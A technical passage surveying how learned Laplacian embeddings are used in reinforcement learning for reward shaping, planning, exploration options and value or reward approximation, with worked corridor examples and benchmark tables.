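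Two more experiments varied the embedding. The first raised d from 2 to 10, where d includes the constant function, so the embeddings had between one and nine useful coordinates. Performance improved and then levelled off. The second collected training data from starting points increasingly concentrated in dead-end rooms. On the 391-state grid, the scaled distances and the shaping results changed little until the concentration became so extreme that much of the maze went unvisited and the graph split into disconnected pieces.

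The paper also used distances to look for bottleneck states, such as doorways, scoring each state by the inverse of its total distance to all others. The scaled embedding marked more plausible places, although only by visual inspection. (The text selects the 20 per cent of states with the lowest scores, but by its own formula central states score highest, so this is probably a slip.)

### Scaling a rotated embedding

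Once each coordinate is divided by its own length factor, rotating the embedding can change the distances between states. In the corridor's rotated copy, both altered coordinates have an eigenvalue estimate of 1.293, so scaling divides every squared distance by the same number.

| Coordinates and scaling | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or rotated, unscaled | 1.15 | 1.85 | 1.71 |
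| Exact, scaled | 0.75 | 1.96 | 2.91 |
| Rotated copy, scaled by its own estimates | 0.89 | 1.43 | 1.32 |

The copy keeps the wrong order. A learning curve can therefore reveal a rotated embedding only when the distances are scaled. This gives GGDO and ALLO a practical advantage over GDO in reward shaping, even when all the coordinates are used.

The advantage is not fundamental, because the span alone determines the correct distances. Let M be the matrix with entries ⟨f_j, Lf_k⟩, the one that the Rayleigh–Ritz procedure uses. If Δ lists the differences between two states in the learned coordinates, the quantity

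ΔM⁻¹Δᵀ

is the same for every basis of the span. For exact eigenvectors, M is diagonal and the formula reduces to dividing each squared difference by its eigenvalue. For the rotated copy, it returns the same 0.75, 1.96 and 2.91 as for the exact eigenvectors.

A GDO embedding usually spreads the constant function over several coordinates, which makes M nearly singular. The experimenter has to remove that direction first, or small training errors in it would dominate the distances. The 2022 test could then compare GDO fairly with other methods, and GDO's low cosine would again be irrelevant.

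### Other influences on the learning curves

The choice of goal can determine the result. In the corridor, the unscaled distance fails when the goal is state 1. With the goal at state 2, the squared distances to states 1, 3 and 4 are 1.15, 0.29 and 1.85, so both neighbours of the goal are correctly closer than state 4. An experiment with goals only near the middle of a maze could miss a fault that goals in the corners would reveal. The 2021 and 2022 papers averaged over several goals to reduce this problem, which helps as long as the goals include both central and corner locations.

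The size of the embedding is harder to control for, because it changes the effect of the mixing weight of one half. Doubling every coordinate doubles the distance but leaves the sparse reward unchanged. Scaling by eigenvalues changes the embedding's size as well as its shape, and an eigenvalue estimate of 0.01 makes a coordinate ten times larger. *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning* describes no adjustment that gives the two embeddings the same typical distance, so part of the speed-up may come from a stronger shaping signal. Size is unlikely to explain all of the speed-up, given the rising distances along some paths. Multiplying the unscaled distances by a constant and rerunning the test would show how much it explains.

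A misleading reward does the most harm to an agent that follows it closely and explores little. Wu and colleagues found that training the embedding during learning worked no better than training it beforehand. They attribute this to random starting positions, which made exploration easy even for a random walk. Random starts also help the sparse-reward agent, because it sometimes begins next to the goal. If the agent always started from one point far from the goal, shaping could help more, but the random policy might fail to collect the data that the embedding needs.

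When the embedding is trained beforehand, a learning curve leaves out the data used to train it. For the 2022 grids, this was 100,000 transitions, compared with 200,000 or 400,000 steps of learning. Leaving out this data makes both the scaled and unscaled embeddings look better relative to the sparse reward, but it does not affect the comparison between them, since they used the same amount.

Adding the negative embedding distance to the reward can change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping avoids this by assigning each state a potential Φ and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′. Over a long episode, the discounted sum of these added terms approaches −Φ at the starting state, whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the same. Setting Φ to the negative embedding distance would reward the agent for progress towards the goal.

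The experiments instead penalize the agent at every step for its distance from the goal. For the corridor with the unscaled embedding and the mixed reward, waiting at state 4 gives a penalty of 1.15 per step. Walking to the goal gives penalties of 1.18, then 1.04, then 0. Walking is better when γ is above about 0.11, so at realistic values of γ the wrong order can only slow learning down.

In a large maze, the shaped reward could make waiting better than going to the goal. With γ = 0.98, the value in the 2018 grid experiments, a 50-step route with a constant penalty per step has a discounted total penalty that is 64 per cent of the total for continuing at that rate forever. An agent would therefore do better to wait in any spot where the penalty per step is less than 64 per cent of that on the route. The sparse half of the reward makes such spots rarer, because it keeps the penalty at 0.5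 or more everywhere except at the goal. An agent that fails to reach the goal may still have learned the best policy for the shaped reward, and the success rate cannot be used to tell this from slow learning.

### Distances as a cost for planning

A planner uses distances differently. It predicts where candidate action sequences would lead and picks the one that ends up nearest to the target, so the ranking of states directly decides what the agent does. Shehmar and colleagues built such a planner in 2026 and named it Augmented Laplacian Planning with Subgoals (ALPS). It works from recorded data in these steps:

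1. ALLO learns 32 eigenvectors and their eigenvalues, and ALPS divides each eigenvector by the root of its eigenvalue.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the recorded states by scaled distance, and the cluster centres become possible subgoals.
3. A shortest-path search finds a route from cluster to cluster.
4. A second search tries out action sequences in a learned model of the environment and prefers those with small squared distances to the next centre.

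A learned policy called the behaviour prior, which imitates the recorded actions, supplies the starting guess for the last step.

To isolate the effect of the embedding, Shehmar and colleagues removed the behaviour prior and compared ALPS with PcLast, an earlier planner of similar design. PcLast learns its embedding by pulling together states that occur close in time and pushing random pairs apart. The table shows the percentage of successful runs in three small mazes. With one cluster there are no subgoals, and the planner uses only the distance to the goal.

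| Maze | Clusters | ALPS without prior | PcLast, rerun | PcLast, as first published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 1 | 94 | 51 | 88 |
| Hallway | 16 | 97 | 62 | 97 |
| Rooms | 1 | 92 | 30 | 69 |
| Rooms | 16 | 96 | 57 | 90 |
| Spiral | 1 | 91 | 35 | 50 |
| Spiral | 16 | 94 | 60 | 89 |

Shehmar and colleagues could not reproduce PcLast's published results, even after discussions with its developers. The advantage over PcLast with 16 clusters mostly disappears against the published numbers. With one cluster, it remains large in Rooms and Spiral, where the route to the goal is least like a straight line. The one-cluster result is stronger evidence for the embedding distance, because subgoals can compensate for an embedding that is accurate only over short ranges.

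The full planner also did well on OGBench, a benchmark in which simulated robots must reach goals after learning only from recorded data. In the "stitch" tasks below, the agent has to combine short recordings into longer routes.

| Task | ALPS | Best of six rival methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, giant maze, stitch | 98 | 50 |
| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 92 | 2 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, stitch | 62 | 3 |
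| Ball, maze with teleporters, stitch | 13 | 44 |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 2 | 40 |

These scores measure the whole system, not just the embedding. Without the behaviour prior, the planner never succeeded with the ant in the medium and large stitch mazes. The ablations remove the planner's parts and vary the numbers of clusters and eigenvectors, but they do not replace the scaled distance with the unscaled one. ALPS also trains on multi-step pairs, with γ = 0.6 in the maze tasks. By the formula above, when transitions are symmetric, its squared distance gives the commute-time part a weight of 0.4 and the unscaled part a weight of 0.6. The results therefore support planning with Laplacian distances more than they support the scaling.

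The number of eigenvectors mattered more here than in reward shaping. On the "navigate" recordings, which contain longer journeys, the ant succeeded with two eigenvectors in 33 per cent of runs in the large maze and in none in the giant one. With 16, it succeeded in 94 and 51 per cent, and success in the giant maze was still rising at 48 eigenvectors, where it reached 76 per cent. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, obtained their best shaping results with a single coordinate. A planner has only the distance to go on, and two smooth functions cannot locate the target precisely, whereas a shaped agent can also learn the last part of the route from the sparse reward.

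The two failures in the table point to limits of the distance itself. A teleporter sends the agent at random to one of several exits, one of which is a dead end. The trip is one-way, but ALLO learns from a symmetrised Laplacian, and any distance is the same in both directions. The embedding therefore places entrances and exits close together, and the planner heads for the teleporter whenever the goal is near an exit. An embedding could match the exact eigenvectors of the symmetrised matrix perfectly and still send the agent into the dead end. Shehmar and colleagues suggest replacing the commute time with the hitting time, which counts only the outward journey.

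With two cubes, the Laplacian describes the whole scene, so two states with the same arm movement but different resting places for the idle cube can be far apart in the embedding, even though the idle cube is irrelevant to the task. Shehmar and colleagues propose a separate embedding for each object.

### Nearest neighbours at a water treatment plant

*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* uses embedding distances for a pilot filtration unit at a water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, where nobody can compute the exact eigenvectors. Before deploying an agent that predicts future sensor readings, the engineers want to choose its learning rate. They have no simulator, so they build a substitute from recorded data. The substitute finds the three recorded states most similar to the current one and uses what followed them to generate the next state.

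*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* tests two measures of similarity, distance in the 142 raw sensor features and distance in a learned Laplacian embedding. The embedding has 64 coordinates, trained with GDO and left unscaled. Rotation is harmless here because it doesn't change any state's nearest neighbours. Scaling could change them, but the wrong orderings described above mainly involve distant states, and this application needs only the closest ones.

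The first part of the test compares 30,000 steps of generated readings with the real record, and for membrane pressure the Laplacian version looked closer to it. The second part checks whether the learning rates that do well or badly on the substitute do the same on held-out data from the plant. Both versions generally ranked the learning rates correctly, but the raw features matched the real pattern best for two of the three sensors, water temperature and turbidity.

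The paper suggests that the embedding did worse on temperature and turbidity because the team had tuned it for membrane pressure. The team had no exact eigenvectors, so it selected embeddings by two substitute scores. One, called dynamics awareness, measures how well an embedding preserves the relations between states in time. The other detects embeddings that give different states nearly the same vector. The team required at least 0.95 on the second score and then took the embedding with the highest value on the first. Neither score depends on which sensor the agent has to predict, so a high value could not guarantee that the nearest neighbours would be useful for temperature or turbidity.

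## Exploration: scoring eigenvectors by the behaviours they produce

Exploration methods use an embedding's coordinates one at a time, whereas reward shaping and planning mostly use distances, which a rotation leaves unchanged. A random walk tends to stay near its starting point, so Machado and colleagues gave the agent options, which are behaviours it can follow for many steps before choosing again. Each option climbs or descends one eigenvector, so a rotated embedding produces different options. Researchers can therefore score individual coordinates by how far the options carry the agent and how quickly they get it across a maze.

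### Climbing one eigenvector

An option consists of a policy, a rule for stopping and a set of states in which the agent may start it. The option that climbs eigenvector e receives the reward

r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

for a step from s to s′, and a second option with the opposite reward descends. In the standard definition, which *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions* (2025) restates, the agent can start the option wherever some action promises a positive total reward, and the option ends everywhere else. If the agent considers only its next reward, it walks uphill to the nearest peak and stops.

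With an exact eigenvector e, a climb that starts where e is negative continues at least until e reaches zero. Under L = D − A, the differences e(x) − e(y) between a state x and its neighbours y add up to λe(x). If e(x) is negative and λ is positive, at least one neighbour must have a higher value, so x is not a peak. In a building with several rooms, the early eigenvectors often change sign near a doorway, and the option then takes the agent through it.

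A mixture of eigenvectors with different eigenvalues lacks this property. In the corridor, the exact second eigenvector has its only peak at state 1 and its only trough at state 4, so its two options run from end to end. The rotated copy's second coordinate has a trough at state 3, inside the corridor, and a second peak at state 4, with value −0.108. Its third coordinate has a peak at state 2 and an extra trough at state 1. An experimenter without the exact eigenvectors can subtract a coordinate's mean and look for a peak below zero or a trough above zero, either of which is a sign of mixing.

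Many other errors do not change the set of options. Adding a constant to a coordinate or doubling it does not change the directions in which it increases. Flipping its sign exchanges the climbing and descending options, and swapping two coordinates only renumbers the options.

### Option length and travel between rooms

In 2021, Wang and colleagues compared the options from GDO, GGDO and the exact eigenvectors. They trained two options per coordinate with DQN, using positions as input. They left out GGDO's first coordinate because it is constant, which gave GGDO 18 options. The discount factor was 0, so each option maximized only the immediate reward, and it ended at a local maximum or minimum.

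Their first measure is the average option length, which is the number of steps the agent follows an option before it ends, averaged over every starting state and the coordinate's two options. GGDO's options varied in length from coordinate to coordinate, while GDO's were all similarly short. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent needs long options to reach distant areas and short ones to search nearby.

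The second measure is travel time, in steps, between the sixteen rooms of GridRoom. An agent chooses at random among the four ordinary actions and its options until it reaches the target room. Wang and colleagues ran 50 trajectories from every starting cell and averaged the two directions. With GDO's options, the agent typically needed more steps to reach distant rooms than nearby ones, whereas with GGDO's it needed about the same number for both. They present both measures as plots, without numbers.

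The test compares an almost exact embedding with one that looks randomly rotated, judging by their cosine scores on GridRoom. It does not show how the options would perform at a cosine of 0.8 or 0.9, or whether errors in GDO's span contributed to the result. Repeating the test with randomly rotated exact eigenvectors would isolate the effect of rotation.

The discount factor of 0 also makes every local peak a stopping point. With a higher discount factor, an option can pass through lower values to reach a higher peak. Suppose an option that climbs the copy's second coordinate starts at state 4. The three steps to state 1 have rewards of −0.437, 0.383 and 0.977, and their discounted sum is positive once γ exceeds about 0.5.

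The next table gives both measures for the corridor. The agent chooses with equal probability among its two actions and every option that does not end in its current state. Without options, a random walk takes 12 steps on average from one end to the other.

| Coordinates | Average option length, γ = 0 | Steps from end to end, γ = 0 | Average option length, γ = 0.9 | Steps from end to end, γ = 0.9 |
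|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 2nd and 3rd | 1.00 | 5.4 | 1.00 | 5.4 |
| Rotated copy | 0.75 | 7.8 | 1.25 | 5.8 |

With γ = 0, the exact eigenvectors do better on both measures. With γ = 0.9, the copy's options are longer than those from the exact eigenvectors, and the difference in travel time almost disappears. The 2021 result may therefore overstate how much rotation harms an agent with more far-sighted options.

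### Counting peaks and troughs

In 2023 Gomez and colleagues linked short options to the extra peaks and troughs in GGDO's coordinates on GridRoom-64. Options end at peaks and troughs, so having more of these points shortens trajectories and, they argue, reduces exploration. They did not test this with an exploration experiment, and they left the effect on other algorithms to future work.

The number of local extrema would be an easy score to compute, but it can disagree sharply with the cosine. If the learned second coordinate in a corridor of several hundred states is the exact one plus one eighth of the ninth eigenvector, its cosine with the exact eigenvector is still 0.992. The ninth eigenvector has eight half-waves to the second's one, so its slopes are about eight times as steep, and adding an eighth of it reverses the direction of the climb in four places. One of these is close to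 the middle of the corridor, and a short-sighted option would stop there.

A mean cosine of 0.99 therefore does not guarantee long options. The eigenvalue estimate is a better warning because it also depends on slopes. In this example, it would be almost twice the true value.

When eigenvalues repeat, option length depends on which correct basis the network learns, so longer options do not always indicate greater accuracy. In an open 15-by-15 room, climbing the eigenvector that varies from left to right takes the agent to a wall, in 7 steps on average. Any mixture of it with its top-to-bottom counterpart is an equally exact eigenvector, but climbing a mixture takes the agent to a corner, in 14 steps on average.

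### Exploring with approximate eigenvectors

The 2021 test collected data by starting the agent at locations throughout the maze, which removes much of the difficulty of exploration. Klissarov and Machado (2023) made this criticism in *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* and added that coordinates are an unusually easy input. Their agent, deep covering eigenoptions (DCEO), uses GGDO to learn approximate eigenvectors while it explores, with images as input in most tasks.

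DCEO trains a DQN-style learner on the task's reward and a separate set of options on the learned coordinates. When the agent explores instead of taking the action with the highest estimated value, it often follows a randomly chosen option. Each option ends with probability 1/10 at every step, rather than at a peak, because accurate value estimates are hard to obtain with neural networks. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, gives the same reason for random endings being more common with neural estimates.

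Because options end at random, they average about ten steps regardless of the coordinates, so their length is useless as a score. A false peak can still harm exploration, because the agent may hover around it until the option ends. DCEO also rewards only increases in a coordinate, so its arbitrary sign, which the absolute cosine ignores, determines which way the option leads.

Klissarov and Machado tested DCEO in a grid of nine rooms, a winding maze and a small Rubik's cube, with 30 seeds each. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps and always started from the same state. DCEO did at least as well as established exploration methods, including one that was given exact counts of the agent's visits to each state. Its lead was largest in the maze. In two 3D navigation tasks, it was the only method to earn rewards consistently. It also scored 2,500 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with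 rare rewards, within a few million steps.

These results showed that approximate eigenvectors can drive exploration, but not how accurate they have to be. Klissarov and Machado call the choice of GGDO over GDO "crucial" for their results. They support this with a figure in which only GGDO's functions resemble the true eigenvectors, but they give no cosine scores and no learning curve for an agent that uses GDO.

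Another experiment by Klissarov and Machado suggests that DCEO tolerates some error. Partway through training in the nine rooms, they moved the start and the goal and closed most of the hallways. The options DCEO had learned by then came from a different graph, but it still adapted faster than the competing methods. They attribute this to both continued learning and old options that were still useful.

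In online learning, the correct eigenvectors also change as the agent collects data. At first the agent has seen only the area around its starting point, and later its data reflect a policy that heads for the goal. The usual ground truth, the eigenvectors of the whole maze under a random policy, is then the wrong reference. DCEO's early options have to be useful before the agent has seen most of the states on which those eigenvectors are defined.

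### Atari, where there are no exact eigenvectors

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, October 2026) introduced Wayfarer, an agent that learns its options with a modified version of ALLO. Wayfarer has six coordinates, the first of which is constant. For each of the other five, it trains one option to increase the coordinate and another to decrease it. Unlike DCEO, Wayfarer also learns to predict the game reward from each option, and it can use these predictions to choose between options.

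Unfamiliar images can cause large errors that ALLO's growing penalty would amplify, so Lintunen and Machado fix the penalty coefficient b at 0.5 and compress extreme outputs. ALLO's stability theorem sets a lower bound of 2 on b, but the proof needs only that b exceed the largest difference among the first d eigenvalues. A value of 0.5 could therefore be enough for six smooth coordinates, though nobody knows the eigenvalues of an Atari game.

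Another modification deliberately changes what the network learns. In *Freeway*, the player crosses a road while cars drive past. When Wayfarer learned from the images alone, its smoothest non-constant coordinate followed the two slowest cars, which the player cannot influence. An option that climbs this coordinate would be rewarded for the cars' movement. Wayfarer therefore also trains the network to infer the agent's actions from pairs of images, and the coordinate then followed the player's position. Performance across the ten test games was worse without this extra training. A coordinate that more accurately approximates the eigenvector for everything on the screen can thus be less useful for exploration.

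The games come from a set chosen for difficult exploration or long delays before reward. Lintunen and Machado trained five runs per game and scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and a human reference gets 1. Wayfarer's median was 0.69. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, its median score was 5,108. The median was 2,524 for DreamerV3, a strong agent that learns a model of the game, and 0 for Rainbow, a standard DQN variant. Wayfarer did much worse than Rainbow in *Beam Rider* and *Skiing*.

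In a shorter comparison with three runs per game, Wayfarer's median was 2.51 times that of a version without options, and its mean was 1.21 times as high. This is good evidence that the options help, but it doesn't measure exploration alone, because options also shorten the chain of decisions between an action and its reward. A version that used options only for exploring was competitive in the games that are hardest to explore but did worse overall.

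Lintunen and Machado also switched off the random endings to see where single options lead, much as the 2021 test did with option length. In the detective game *Private Eye*, after 6 per cent of training, the option for the smoothest non-constant coordinate reached a gun needed for the case, which takes about 600 correct decisions with ordinary actions. The coordinate was clearly informative, but it could have been a mixture of several eigenvectors, especially since Wayfarer uses a discount factor of 0.99, at which an option can continue past a local maximum to a higher one.

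None of the Wayfarer experiments replaces ALLO with GDO or GGDO. The comparison with DCEO cannot show whether the agent needs the individual eigenvectors, because Wayfarer differs from DCEO in several other ways. A direct test would apply a fixed random rotation to the five non-constant coordinates before computing the option rewards and change nothing else. The span and the number of options would stay the same, so a drop in score would measure how much the agent depends on the individual eigenvectors.

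## Approximating values and rewards: scoring the span of the embedding

An agent that predicts values with a weighted sum of all the coordinates does not need the individual eigenvectors, as an option that climbs one of them would, because the weights can undo any mixing. The error of the best weighted sum therefore scores the span of the embedding. Subspace distances also score the span, but they count every missing direction equally, while this error counts a missing direction only as far as the task uses it.

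### Why mixing the coordinates changes nothing

Let v list the value of each state, and let U be the embedding as a matrix with one row per state and one column per coordinate. Linear approximation predicts v by Uw, where w holds one weight per coordinate. The weights with the smallest squared error are w = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀv, so the best prediction is

U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀv.

Now mix the coordinates with any invertible matrix M, so that U becomes UM. The best prediction becomes

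UM(MᵀUᵀUM)⁻¹MᵀUᵀv = U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀv,

because M cancels. The weights change to M⁻¹w, and the error stays the same. This covers unequal stretching and skewing as well as rotation, and it applies equally to a fit of the reward.

In the corridor, a reward of 1 at state 4 and 0 elsewhere has coefficients 0.5, −0.653, 0.5 and −0.271 on the four exact eigenvectors. An embedding with the first three eigenvectors leaves a squared residual of 0.271², or 0.073. For the value function of the random policy with γ = 0.9, these coefficients are multiplied by the weights 10, 2.75, 1 and 0.61 from the first section, and the squared residual is 0.027 out of a squared norm of 28.5. All embeddings in the table include the constant function.

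| Other two coordinates | Squared residual, reward | Squared residual, value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact 2nd and 3rd | 0.073 | 0.027 |
| Rotated copy | 0.073 | 0.027 |
| 2nd and 4th | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3rd and 4th | 0.427 | 3.228 |

The last two embeddings have the same subspace distance, but their value errors differ by a factor of 13.

The reward residual is an unreliable score because it depends heavily on the goal. When the goal moves to state 2, the exact embedding has a residual of 0.427, while the embedding without the second eigenvector has only 0.073. Averaging over goals doesn't separate the embeddings, because the residuals for all n possible goal states add up to n − d for any span of dimension d. Every embedding in the table therefore averages 0.25. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) proves a closely related result for the Bellman gap, the mismatch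 between a predicted value and the reward plus the discounted prediction one step later. The average squared size of this gap over random goals or random Gaussian rewards depends only on the number of independent features. The value error does separate the embeddings. Averaged over the four goals, it is 0.09 for the exact span, 0.25 without the third eigenvector and 1.89 without the second.

### Fits that depend on scale or basis

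M cancels only if the fit is exact and has no penalty. Ridge regression adds a penalty of α times the squared length of w to the error. If a coordinate is uncorrelated with the others and has mean square m, this multiplies its weight by m/(m + α). With α = 0.001, a coordinate with mean square 1 loses 0.1 per cent of its weight. If the coordinate is instead scaled to length one over 336 states, it loses 25 per cent, and if training has also halved its length, it loses 57 per cent. An equal loss for all coordinates would not change which states look best, but GDO and GGDO shorten rough coordinates more than smooth ones, so the losses are unequal and can change the ranking.

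Rotation does not affect ridge regression, because it preserves the length of w, but it does affect a penalty on the sum of absolute weights. Rotation also does not affect plain gradient descent, although the weight of a half-length coordinate is learned four times as slowly. The optimiser Adam depends on the basis because it adapts the step for each weight separately. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* fits its reward weights with Adam and a squared penalty, so two embeddings with the same span could produce different agents in its setup.

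A shortcut in fitting rewards can have the same effect. *The Laplacian Keyboard* computes the weights by averaging the product of reward and embedding over sampled states. Ollivier also multiplies this average by the inverse of the coordinates' covariance matrix, which the exact fit requires. The two formulas agree if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have mean square 1, as ALLO's should be. Without the inverse, a coordinate at half its proper length contributes only a quarter of what it should to the reconstructed reward, because its weight is halved too.

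### Connectivity and the error in the value function

Giorgi and colleagues derived a bound on the value error that separates the limits of the exact eigenvectors from the mistakes made in learning them. They work without discounting. The total reward would then grow forever, so they subtract the long-run average reward from every step. With r̄ for the reward after this subtraction, the value function satisfies v = r̄ + Pv, and they fix its average at zero. If v̂ is the best prediction from d learned coordinates, then

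|v − v̂| ≤ |r̄| / √(λ₂λ_{d+1}) + |v| √(2ε / (λ_{d+1} − λ_d)),

where |·| is the root mean square over visited states and ε is the GDO gap, the score from 2018.

The first term remains even with exact eigenvectors. It follows from two bounds. The squared norm of the part of v outside the span of the first d eigenvectors is at most ⟨v, Lv⟩/λ_{d+1}, because every omitted eigenvector has an eigenvalue of at least λ_{d+1}. And ⟨v, Lv⟩ equals ⟨v, r̄⟩, which is at most |r̄|²/λ₂. λ₂, the algebraic connectivity, is small when only a narrow passage joins two large parts of the graph. The second term comes from the earlier inequality between the GDO gap and the principal angles. It becomes infinite if the cut-off splits a repeated eigenvalue, in which case a corollary uses the eigenvectors below the split group instead.

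For symmetric transitions, a simpler argument removes λ₂ from the first term. Each coefficient of v is then the corresponding coefficient of r̄ divided by its eigenvalue, so the omitted part of v is at most |r̄|/λ_{d+1}. In the corridor with the reward at state 4 and three exact coordinates, the error is 0.08, compared with 0.25 for the simpler bound and 0.61 for the general one.

In their main experiment, Giorgi and colleagues used 15-by-15 grids with a uniformly random policy and 20 coordinates. Moving into the goal corner earned +1 and every other move earned −1. They added between 1 and 50 walls without cutting the grid in two, and repeated this over five seeds. They computed the best weights exactly, so that only the features could cause errors. The error rose with the number of walls for both the exact eigenvectors and those learned with GDO. This agrees with the theorem but does not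 isolate the effect of λ₂, since a new wall can only lower the eigenvalues, including λ_{d+1}.

They also varied connectivity by sending the agent to a random cell with probability η at each step. The last column below, which is not in their paper, gives the size of v, calculated from the cosine eigenvectors of an open 15-by-15 room. This is the error of predicting zero everywhere. The same calculation reproduces their errors for the exact eigenvectors at η = 0 and η = 0.9.

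| η | λ₂ | Exact eigenvectors | Learned with GDO | Predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.172 | 1.81 | 1.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.110 | 0.124 | 0.323 | 0.347 |
| 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.0405 | 0.0662 | 0.0675 |
| 0.9 | 0.901 | 0.0059 | 0.0088 | 0.0088 |

Giorgi and colleagues conclude that better connectivity lowers the error. The absolute error does fall, because the value function shrinks, but the error of the exact eigenvectors relative to the size of v rises from 9 to 68 per cent. Random jumps move each non-zero eigenvalue from λ to η + (1 − η)λ but leave the eigenvectors unchanged, so the exact span is the same in every row.

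The learned features did hardly better than predicting zero. Without random jumps, the three smoothest non-constant eigenvectors account for 86 per cent of the squared value function, so the network probably missed much of what they describe. Principal angles would have shown whether it did, but a cosine for the second and third coordinates would not, because their eigenvalues are equal in an open room. The theorem doesn't help here either. The 20th and 21st eigenvalues differ by only 0.018, so the second term is smaller than |v| only if the GDO gap is below 0.009, about half a per cent of the optimal objective.

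In a further test on 10-by-10 grids, with goals in each corner and at the centre, the learned features had a larger error than the eigenvectors in most tasks but not all. Learned features can match or do better than the smoothest eigenvectors on some tasks because those eigenvectors are the best choice only against a worst-case reward.

### Rewards that are not smooth

*The Laplacian Keyboard* approximates the reward instead of the value function and then finds the best policy for the approximate reward. Its bound starts from the roughness of the reward, ‖r‖_G = √⟨r, Lr⟩, which is large when neighbouring states have very different rewards. The squared residual after d eigenvectors is at most ‖r‖_G²/λ_d, by the same argument about omitted eigenvectors as before. The largest error at any single state cannot exceed the length of the whole residual. If every reward is wrong by at most δ, the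 error in the discounted total is at most δ(1 + γ + γ² + …), or δ/(1 − γ). Together these steps give

max |v* − v*_d| ≤ ‖r‖_G / ((1 − γ)√λ_d),

where v* and v*_d are the optimal value functions for the true and the approximate reward. The paper's control experiments use γ = 0.98, which multiplies the reward error by up to 50.

For the corridor with I − P, γ = 0.9 and a reward for arriving at state 4, the error bound is 7.07. The actual error is 0.73, compared with optimal values between 8.1 and 10, and the best policy is still to walk right. In the 104-state Four-Rooms maze, the bound held for all four rewards tested. It came closer to the actual error as eigenvectors were added, and smooth rewards had smaller errors than rough ones.

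The bound is weak for a reward at a single goal cell. If the cell is away from the walls of a four-action grid, the reward has a roughness of 1, so the bound on the reward error is 1/√λ_d. Predicting zero reward everywhere gives an error of 1, so the bound improves on that only when λ_d exceeds 1, which takes roughly half of all the eigenvectors.

An embedding can therefore match the eigenvectors perfectly and still have a large task error, because the match concerns only d functions and a reward can point in any of n directions. From the sum of residuals above, d coordinates capture on average a share d/n of a single-cell reward, which is about 5 per cent for five coordinates in Four-Rooms. *The Laplacian Keyboard* shows that, for one goal in Four-Rooms, the optimal policy for the reward reconstructed from five exact eigenvectors never reaches the goal, although this embedding would get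 a perfect score on GDO gap, cosine or subspace distance.

Value functions are easier to approximate than rewards because they average the reward over many future steps. In the corridor, the embedding missed 7 per cent of the squared reward but only 0.1 per cent of the squared value. But most of the squared value comes from the constant part of the value function, which doesn't help an agent choose between actions. Without that part, the embedding missed 0.8 per cent.

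### Zero-shot tests

Zero-shot reinforcement learning tests the reward fit through the agent's behaviour. The agent first learns features and a range of policies without any reward, then receives a reward function and must act well without further training. Methods usually rely on successor features, which are the expected discounted sums of each embedding coordinate over the states that follow an action. If the reward is a weighted sum of coordinates, applying the same weights to the successor features gives the value of each action. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the standard approach for a reward outside the span is to use its best linear approximation.

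In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022), Touati, Rapin and Ollivier compared many kinds of features in this way, including random networks, contrastive learning and Laplacian eigenfunctions learned with the graph drawing objective. The Laplacian features came second overall, behind forward-backward (FB) representations, which learn features and successor features together. The graph drawing objective leaves the rotation of its coordinates arbitrary, so this good result did not require the individual eigenvectors. That fits Ollivier's later statement that the values and policies obtained from successor features depend only on the span of the features.

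Ollivier also asked which span is best for policies that stay close to a reference policy and face random goals or rewards. In deterministic environments with γ near 1, the best span comes from inverting I − γP and then symmetrising the result, whereas the usual Laplacian symmetrises first. The two methods agree if transitions are reversible, as in a grid under a random policy, but generally differ for a moving body, which cannot reverse its velocity in one step. As γ approaches 0, the best features are rough ones, because the agent has to compare immediate rewards. Exact Laplacian eigenvectors are therefore not always the ideal target, even for an agent that uses only the span.

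Choosing actions can also require a larger span than predicting state values. In the corridor, a step to the right turns the third eigenvector into (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a component of 0.383 along the missing fourth eigenvector. A step to the left produces the opposite component. Averaging over the random policy's actions cancels these components and keeps vectors in the span, but a single action can take them out of it. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* avoids this problem by computing eigenvectors over state-action pairs. Each successor feature is then its eigenvector multiplied by 1/(1 − γp), where p is the eigenvalue of the symmetrised transition matrix, and only the reward weights remain to be learned.

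With 128 of 336 eigenvectors on a small grid, that agent kept nearly the highest possible return whenever the goal moved. Two agents that learned from pixels lost most of their return, but they had less information. The experimenters checked that exact values would have led the first agent along a shortest path from every cell, so its return levelled off slightly below the maximum because of the approximations, which include the limited span.

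### Switching between reward weights

*The Laplacian Keyboard* tests zero-shot control on three simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark with a maximum score of 1,000 per task. Each body has four tasks and three sets of recorded data, and the embedding comes from ALLO. With 50 coordinates, averaged over the data sets, the Laplacian features scored 450 on the cheetah, 509 on the quadruped and 582 on the walker. FB representations scored 552, 470 and 584, and a sign test found no significant difference. (The caption gives these as results for one data set, but they match the average over all three.)

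The framework then goes beyond the span by letting a second policy choose new reward weights every few steps. In the Four-Rooms example, three successive choices of weights, each used for six steps, took the agent to the goal it never reached with fixed weights. On the simulated bodies, the second policy trained for 200,000 steps and chose new weights every five steps. The table gives zero-shot scores for one data set, with the average percentage change from switching weights in brackets.

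| Coordinates | Cheetah | Quadruped | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 (+14,701) | 676 (0) | 42 (+1,399) |
| 3 | 298 (+219) | 588 (−8) | 126 (+393) |
| 10 | 577 (+15) | 618 (+3) | 353 (+447) |
| 20 | 612 (−3) | 591 (+23) | 659 (+59) |
| 50 | 591 (0) | 597 (+26) | 588 (+72) |

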